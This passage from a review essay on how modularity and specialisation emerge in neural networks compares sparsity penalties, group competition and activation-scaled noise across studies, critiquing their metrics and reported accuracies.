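Shi and colleagues suggest that the early layers keep intermediate results that several rules need. In their account, later layers transform these results until the rules' effects are easier to separate, and the sparsity penalty can then remove the weights that a rule doesn't need. They support this by proving that, in a simplified linear model, a sparsity penalty finds the right weights if the relevant and irrelevant signals are not too strongly correlated. They present the proof as a possible interpretation, since it doesn't describe how the real network trains.

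A simpler explanation is the design of the outputs. A weight into a third-layer neuron can affect the results only through that neuron. If the output layer is linear, all 300 weights into the neuron affect the five rules in the same proportions, before the top quarter is selected. These proportions depend on the neuron's 35 outgoing weights. If the penalty leaves only its connections to the multiplication outputs, every weight into the neuron gets a perfect score. M in the third block therefore largely measures how the penalty prunes connections to outputs that the researchers had already separated.

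A second-layer neuron can affect the outputs through as many as 300 third-layer neurons. It specialises only if nearly all the neurons it still influences contribute to the same rule, and a first-layer neuron has even more routes to the outputs. Specialisation should therefore weaken with distance from the outputs, even if the deeper features are no easier to separate. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they specified the separate outputs in advance. A good test would give the network one group of seven outputs for all five rules, with an extra input indicating which rule to apply.

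M also needs a chance baseline. If each rule's important weights were a random quarter of a block, all with equal effects, M would be about 0.51. If they were a random 5 per cent, M would be about 0.88, because two rules would rarely need the same weight. So a penalty that leaves fewer important weights can raise M without grouping them. M is well below 0.51 in the blocks of the unpenalised networks, so their rules share more weights than they would by chance. For the penalised networks, one could estimate the baseline by shuffling each rule's selected weights within a block and recalculating M.

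The score M describes weights, so it isn't directly comparable with counts of specialised neurons in InceptionV1. A few neurons with large effects can dominate it, no matter how many of the others are shared. A neuron that works only for multiplication may still be polysemantic, because it may respond to several unrelated patterns of digits.

### Competition at three depths

Rossigneux and Haroun, in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, made groups of neurons compete and varied the layer where the competition took place. Their network sorts photographs into 100 ImageNet categories, using three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers of 512 neurons. They divided one or two of the fully connected layers into four groups. Only the group with the strongest activation stays on for each photograph. Two extra loss terms encourage a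 clear winner for each photograph and equal use of the groups overall. The method resembles a mixture of experts without a separate router.

The extra terms don't use the category labels, so any link between groups and categories has to develop in training. Rossigneux and Haroun measured this link as mutual information, which is how much knowing the winning group reduces uncertainty about the category. The value is 0 if they are unrelated, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if each group always wins for its own 25 categories. The comparison network in the table has no competition, so its "winner" is the most active of four arbitrary groups.

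| Fully connected layer with competition | Accuracy without competition | Accuracy with competition | Information without competition | Information with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58.8% | 57.2% | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Second | 57.9% | 58.1% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Third | 58.8% | 59.1% | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Second and third | 58.1% | 59.4% | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.62 and 0.31 |

Rossigneux and Haroun conclude that the first of these layers is too early, because its features are still general and forcing a choice removes useful shared computation. They report a loss of 3.04 per cent there in the text, but the accuracies in their table differ by only 1.64 percentage points. Each row also comes from a single training run. When they repeated the second-layer experiment, competition lowered average accuracy from 58.8 to 57.8 per cent, so the small gains in the table are probably noise.

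Information rose with depth when one layer had competition and when none did. The last layers are closest to the category outputs, so this may be the same effect of distance as in the five-rule network. But when both later layers had competition, the second layer carried twice as much information as the third, so the deepest layer isn't always the most specialised.

Ablation gave a different ranking. In networks with competition in both layers, Rossigneux and Haroun removed each group and measured how much more accuracy fell on the categories for which it usually won than on the others. The difference was 11.0 percentage points in the second layer and 18.2 in the third, compared with 10.6 and 6.8 in a network without competition. Competition greatly increased the information in the second layer but hardly changed this difference there. The evidence for functional modules is much stronger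 in the third layer.

### Noise, and the layer where signals mix

The tasks so far have separate outputs or categories at the end, which makes it hard to distinguish an effect of depth from an effect of the task. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) changed where a task requires signals to mix. Their basic network has four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and four outputs, and each output is a different nonlinear function of one input. The network can either keep the four signals separate throughout or mix them and undo the mixing later, and ordinary training produces networks that mix them.

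Adding noise of a fixed size to the activations during training made no difference. When the noise grew with the activation, four separate groups of neurons formed. The average squared error that this noise causes in the inputs to the next layer is

σ² Σ w² |h|^α,

where h is a neuron's activation, w is one of its outgoing weights and σ is the strength of the noise. If α is 0, the noise has a fixed size and the error depends only on the weights. Mixing the signals by a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so training has no reason to separate them.

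If α is 2, the noise is proportional to the activation. When σ is 0.1, a neuron with an activation of 2 and two outgoing weights of 0.5 adds 0.01 × 2 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.02 to the error. Training can reduce this error by keeping a neuron's activation near zero when its signal isn't needed, which is easier if the neuron carries only one signal. Qian and colleagues got the same four groups without noise by adding the expression for this error to the loss as a penalty. The penalty worked less well with tanh and sigmoid neurons, which fits the earlier finding that tanh networks rarely form separate groups of neurons.

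Qian and colleagues then trained networks with this penalty on two tasks that require mixing. In one, the network has to combine the second and third inputs before applying the four functions. In the other, it has to apply the functions first and then combine the second and third results. With early mixing, the first layer had three groups and all later layers had four. With late mixing, the layers had four separate groups until the last layer, where the second and third signals combined.

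The same network can become fully separated in its later layers or lose its separation there, depending on the task. This supports the simpler explanation of the five-rule results. All the rules in that network start from the same two numbers and end in separate outputs, so the early layers should be shared and the later ones specialised. In an image classifier, specialisation could instead fade with depth if colour and shape are useful separately at first but the network has to combine them to recognise an object.

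In another experiment, the network had four separate blocks, one for each input, followed by three fully connected layers. Either part could have computed the nonlinear functions. When the blocks were one layer deep, the fully connected layers did some of this computation. Blocks with two or more layers did nearly all of it, even when Qian and colleagues added more fully connected layers. A separate part of a network may therefore need a certain depth before it can compute a function entirely by itself.

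Mild dropout, which randomly switched off 5 per cent of activations during training, also produced separate groups. This makes it less likely that dropout spreads features across the branches in InceptionV1's last block. But InceptionV1 uses much heavier dropout, and its categories have much more in common than four unrelated functions do.

Separation has drawbacks in these networks too. Stronger noise made the groups clearer but increased the error on new examples. The penalty avoids the randomness of noise, but training with it still takes a lot of data to find the groups, because the network has to learn that each output doesn't depend on the other three inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as D × m^D, where D is the number of functions and m is the number of examples one function needs. If m is 10, two functions need about 200 examples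 and four need about 40,000.

### Constraints and their costs

| Study | What the researchers imposed | Where specialisation arose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Béna and Goodman | Few connections between two modules | In whole modules, mainly when Q was close to its maximum | Lower accuracy with fewer connections |
| *What Matters in Branch Specialization?* | Two branches, with both tasks trained together or in rapid alternation | In whole branches, less reliably when they were identical | No clear cost; sharing tasks went with higher error |
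| Shi and colleagues | A penalty on absolute weights | Mostly in the last of three blocks, next to separate outputs | Unclear |
| Rossigneux and Haroun | One active group out of four | More in later layers, with an exception when two layers had competition | 1.6 points in the first layer (one run), 0.9 in the second (average) |
| Qian and colleagues | Noise that grows with activation, or an equivalent penalty | In every layer except where the task mixes signals | Higher error with strong noise, and a need for much more data |

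It is unclear how much the penalty lowers accuracy in the five-rule network, because Shi and colleagues mostly report accuracy relative to the full network, which has the same penalty. In a shorter experiment, a network trained on all five rules got 76 per cent of the binary digits right, while separate networks for each rule got 87 per cent. Both kinds had the penalty, so the difference comes from sharing a network rather than from specialising within it.

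The four-function networks also support Dorrell and colleagues' view that neurons can mix signals even when the network has enough neurons to separate them. With 32 neurons per layer in both cases, these networks mix the signals when trained without suitable noise or a suitable penalty, and separate them when trained with either.
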